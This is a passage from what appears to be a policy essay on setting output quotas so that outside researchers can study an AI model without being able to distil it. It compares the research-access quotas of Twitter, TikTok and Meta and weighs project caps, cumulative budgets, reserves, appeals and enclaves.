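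The hidden summary in DProvDB has no close equivalent either. A provider could return the same stored answer to everyone who sends the same prompt, so duplicates would add nothing to a pool. This would work for standard test questions, but not for a study of how much the model's answers vary. Answers to different prompts would still add information to the pool.

The size of a distillation budget is therefore a judgement. The provider can improve that judgement by training its own student models on 4,000, 12,000 and 40,000 outputs, choosing the prompts as a distiller would, and measuring the gains. It should start with a student about as capable as a competitor's best model, since a weaker one may learn more or less from the same data. It would have to repeat the tests as training methods improved, and someone would still have to decide how large a gain is acceptable.

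### Quotas on social media research

Social media platforms have years of experience with research quotas, which they set to protect their users and servers, not to prevent distillation. The platforms differ in who holds the quota.

| Programme | Who holds the quota | Main limit | Effect of adding a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic track, from 2021 | The project | 10 million posts a month | None |
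| TikTok's research tools | The approved team | 1,000 requests and up to 100,000 records a day | None at the same institution |
| Meta Content Library | Each researcher | 500,000 records in any seven days | Another 500,000 records |

Twitter reviewed each application by hand and gave approved researchers 20 times the standard monthly allowance, according to Tornes (2021) in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*. Applicants had to work or study at an academic institution, have a defined project and avoid commercial use. According to *Tweet caps*, Twitter counts everything that a project's apps collect toward one total, so registering a second app does not raise the allowance. Tornes does not say whether two members of a team could each have had their own project, which would have doubled the team's allowance.

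TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits a team to a lead researcher and up to nine collaborators, whom TikTok reviews. The lead researcher must remove collaborators who leave, and the whole team shares one quota. Collaborators at another institution need a separate application, so a joint study by three universities could apparently receive three quotas. Separate applications make administrative sense because each university answers for its own staff, but the three groups have more reason to share data than unrelated teams do.

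Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* sets the quota per person, so ten colleagues can collect five million records a week between them, whereas a ten-person TikTok team can collect at most 700,000. Meta's rules do close two smaller gaps. A researcher has one budget across the website and the API, so switching between them doesn't provide a second. Meta also reserves part of the budget for queries that are still running, which prevents a researcher from starting several large queries at once and passing the limit before the first one finishes.

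The unit a budget counts matters too. TikTok counts requests, each of which can return up to 100 records, but the Weizenbaum Institute's *When and how to use the official TikTok API* (2024) reports that they rarely do. A team studying an obscure topic may therefore use up its quota after collecting only a fraction of the 100,000 records. Twitter counted posts, and counted each post only once a day even if several queries returned it. Tholoniat and colleagues also rejected limits on the number of calls, because many calls reveal nothing about the user. For distillation, output tokens are a better unit than requests, as explained above.

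Secure research environments can have quotas as well. Meta requires researchers to use its API in its own secure environment or in the SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave, which a third party runs. The personal quotas still apply there. TikTok caps researchers in its Virtual Compute Environment at 5,000 records a day during a test stage, a twentieth of the usual limit.

### What counts as one project

A group can weaken a project cap by splitting up. If a team of four applies as two projects of two, each pair can collect 4,000 outputs a month without exceeding the per-person limit or the project cap, so the four together can collect 8,000 again. If all 15 projects did this, the programme's total would return to 120,000.

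The provider could instead allow 1,000 outputs for each member, up to the same 4,000 for a team of four. The team would then gain nothing by splitting, because two pairs would get 2,000 each. But a team could add people who do no work, and each would bring another 1,000.

No formula based only on the number of members can prevent teams from gaining budget both by splitting up and by adding names. Let *f*(*n*) be the budget of a project with *n* members. A team of four gains nothing by splitting into two pairs only if *f*(4) is at least twice *f*(2). A team of two gains nothing by adding two names only if *f*(4) is no more than *f*(2). Both conditions hold only if *f*(2) is zero, so the provider has to look at what the projects do and who runs them.

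Sharing a lead researcher, grant or dataset suggests that two projects are really one. The provider could join such projects into a group, as Zhang and He suggest for analysts who might collude, and give the group one budget. But if it counted every connection, the groups could become too large. Suppose each of the 15 projects shares a statistician with the next. All 15 would end up in one group, and 60 people would have to share 4,000 outputs. It would be more reasonable to join projects automatically when they have the same lead researcher, and to have a person review other connections.

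The provider should define what counts as a project before it publishes the cap. If it decides case by case after people have applied, honest groups will not know how to organise their work, and some will suspect favouritism.

### Shared staff and successor projects

A researcher who works on three projects should keep one personal allowance of 2,000 queries, because a new allowance with each project would give her 6,000. Her requests also need a project label so the provider knows which project's budget to reduce. She could label a busy project's requests as belonging to a quiet one, but a reviewer who compared a sample of requests with the project descriptions might notice.

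Setting a budget is harder for a successor project, because members keep the outputs when the old project ends. Suppose a project collected 24,000 outputs and two of its four members then start another. If the aim is to limit what one party holds, the new project should start with all 24,000 already counted, rather than half, because each of the two may have a full copy.

Applying this rule to everyone would be harsh. A student from a large laboratory would bring its whole query count to any group that hired her, and groups might prefer applicants who had never used the model. The provider could instead carry the total over only when the lead researcher stays the same or the new project continues the old one's work. Some distillers would evade this narrower rule by naming a different lead researcher. The provider has much less need for such a rule in an enclave, where it can delete the old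 files or confirm that they never left.

### Renewable or cumulative allowances

All three social media quotas renew, so a year of continuous use would allow 120 million posts for a Twitter project, 36.5 million records for a TikTok team and 26 million for one Meta researcher. LinkedIn's system also renews each analyst's privacy budget after a set period. The earlier privacy losses remain, so an analyst who keeps the old answers can eventually learn more than one period's budget allows.

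In the example, a project cap that renews at 4,000 outputs a month allows 48,000 in a year and 144,000 in three years, which is as many as the twelve researchers in the earlier example collected in six months. The project cap slows pooling, but a patient group can still reach the same total.

A cumulative budget avoids this. The provider might give a one-year project 24,000 outputs in total, with no more than 4,000 in any month. The monthly limit gives reviewers time to notice a problem before the project uses its whole budget. The monthly cap of 40,000 on the model needs a cumulative limit as well, or the programme could release 480,000 outputs a year.

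Honest projects will sometimes use up a cumulative budget by accident. *Initial Thoughts on Twitter's Academic Research Product* (2021) describes an attempt to download the posts of a few hundred popular accounts, one of which turned out to post hundreds of thousands of times a month. It also calculates that a live collection could exhaust the monthly cap of 10 million posts by the second day. Such a mistake would delay a project by a few weeks under a renewable cap, but could end it under a cumulative one. A provider should show researchers how much of their budget they have used, as Meta does, and restore outputs lost to an obvious error.

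The provider should also decide when the budget will no longer be needed. It protects little once people can freely download an equally capable model.

### Keeping some of the budget in reserve

When projects share a total, the provider has to keep early or heavy users from taking all of it. In the system that Gaboardi and colleagues designed, whoever deposits a dataset decides how much of its privacy budget to keep for future analysts. A provider could similarly guarantee each of the 15 projects 2,000 of its 40,000 monthly outputs and keep the remaining 10,000 in reserve. A project that needed more could draw on the reserve until it reached its cap of 4,000.

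Five projects could then take the full 4,000 while the other ten still had 2,000 each. One hostile or careless project could take only 2,000 from the reserve. *Big Bird* applies the same principle in its limits, which prevent any site from using much of the common budget by itself.

If several projects want the reserve at once, the provider could pick among them at random and release a few hundred outputs at a time, much as Pujol and colleagues choose whose query comes next. Serving projects in the order they ask would favour anyone with a script that sends requests at midnight on the first of the month. Unused guarantees could go into the reserve in the last week of the month. The provider would also have to set aside some of the budget for projects it approves later in the year.

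### When the budget is too small for the research

A budget small enough to hinder a distiller may also be too small for a proper evaluation. For example, a project that needs to ask 1,000 test questions five times each to see how consistent the model is would need 5,000 outputs, which is more than its monthly cap.

Finding rare faults takes even more queries. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 5,000 answers, a project that collects 4,000 has a 55 percent chance of seeing it even once. For a 95 percent chance, it would need about 15,000. A provider that refused the larger number would reduce the risk of copying, but it would also keep outsiders from finding faults in its model. Some providers might not mind that, so someone other than the people who set the budget should also hear appeals.

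The platforms' record on appeals is not encouraging. TikTok invites researchers to explain why they need a higher quota but says it can't grant exceptions. Meta tells them to contact its support service. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* reports that TikTok had not answered the group's reports of technical faults. The group's collaborators in Munich had applied for access in August 2024 and received no decision, even after contacting TikTok twice.

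Platforms can also ban researchers or close a programme at any stage, with little recourse, as CSMaP's *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* points out. Twitter announced that it would end free API access when many projects depended on it. Twitter's later list of caps has no academic tier, and its Pro tier allows one million posts a month, a tenth of what approved researchers used to get.

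An AI company could promise to answer appeals within, say, ten working days, and keep part of its reserve for urgent safety work. It could also run large tests itself on questions that researchers supply, and return only the scores. The researchers would have to trust the company's results unless they could inspect a random sample of the answers.

### More outputs in return for closer review

Some projects could get a larger budget by accepting more supervision. The ordinary budget of 4,000 queries a month might come with light checks. A team that needed 20,000 would have to explain why, work in an enclave and let a reviewer examine anything it wanted to take out.

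Reviewing 20,000 outputs at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 500 would take less than an hour and a half, but the sample might look reasonable even if the whole collection would make a good training set. The reviewer should therefore also ask what the files are for and whether a table of scores would be enough.

A larger budget also gives impostors more to gain. A distiller could set up a fake research institute with a website, registration papers and four employees. In the example, ten such institutes would have 40,000 outputs a month, the whole model's budget. The provider therefore needs the organisation checks described earlier. It can also give new institutions a small allowance and raise it as they publish credible work, though this would also delay honest new institutes.

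A cap on each institution would limit what colluding projects at one university could take. If the 15 projects were spread evenly over five universities, a cap of 8,000 outputs per university would reduce the most that three colluding projects could take from 12,000 to 8,000, and would hold the overall total to 40,000 even without a separate model cap. But a university with six projects would have only about 1,300 outputs for each, which would give its researchers a reason to apply through a partner elsewhere. A shell institute would also receive its own 8,000. An institutional cap is most useful where the provider can set a higher cap for a university with many projects than for a new, unknown institute.

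### Where a budget for the whole model can work

A whole-model budget suits an enclave because the provider knows who is inside and is not trying to sell as many answers as possible. The provider can also apply the budget only to outputs that leave the enclave. If one project then used up the month's 40,000 exports, the others would have to wait to export their files but could continue their experiments.

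Kifer and colleagues suggest that users who share one budget should often be able to see each other's outputs. In an enclave, this could save money and avoid repeated work. It would add little distillation risk if the provider had chosen the 40,000 on the assumption that one party might get them all. Some researchers would object to showing rivals their unpublished work, so outputs might be shared only after publication or a fixed delay.

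On a public API, a million customers making 20 exchanges a day each would use 40,000 in less than three minutes. To serve them for a month, the provider would need a budget of 600 million exchanges, and Alibaba's reported campaign would have used only about 8 percent of that. A budget large enough for honest customers does almost nothing to stop a distiller. If the provider set it lower, a competitor could deliberately use it up and leave everyone else without service. The provider also earns money from every exchange, so it would probably raise the limit whenever usage approached it.

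A public provider can cap each verified organisation or each group of accounts that it has linked. Suppose each verified organisation may make a million exchanges a month unless it explains why it needs more. Matching Alibaba's reported average of about 50 million a month would then take about 50 organisations, each of which would have to pass the checks and avoid being linked to the others. An honest company with a popular product would also reach the limit, but it could show the provider its product and customers.

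The provider could still set a whole-model budget for a kind of output it does not sell in bulk. For example, it might sell summaries of its model's reasoning to everyone and let approved researchers collect a total of 40,000 full reasoning traces. Ordinary customers would not compete for that budget, and the researchers could study the summaries without using any of it.
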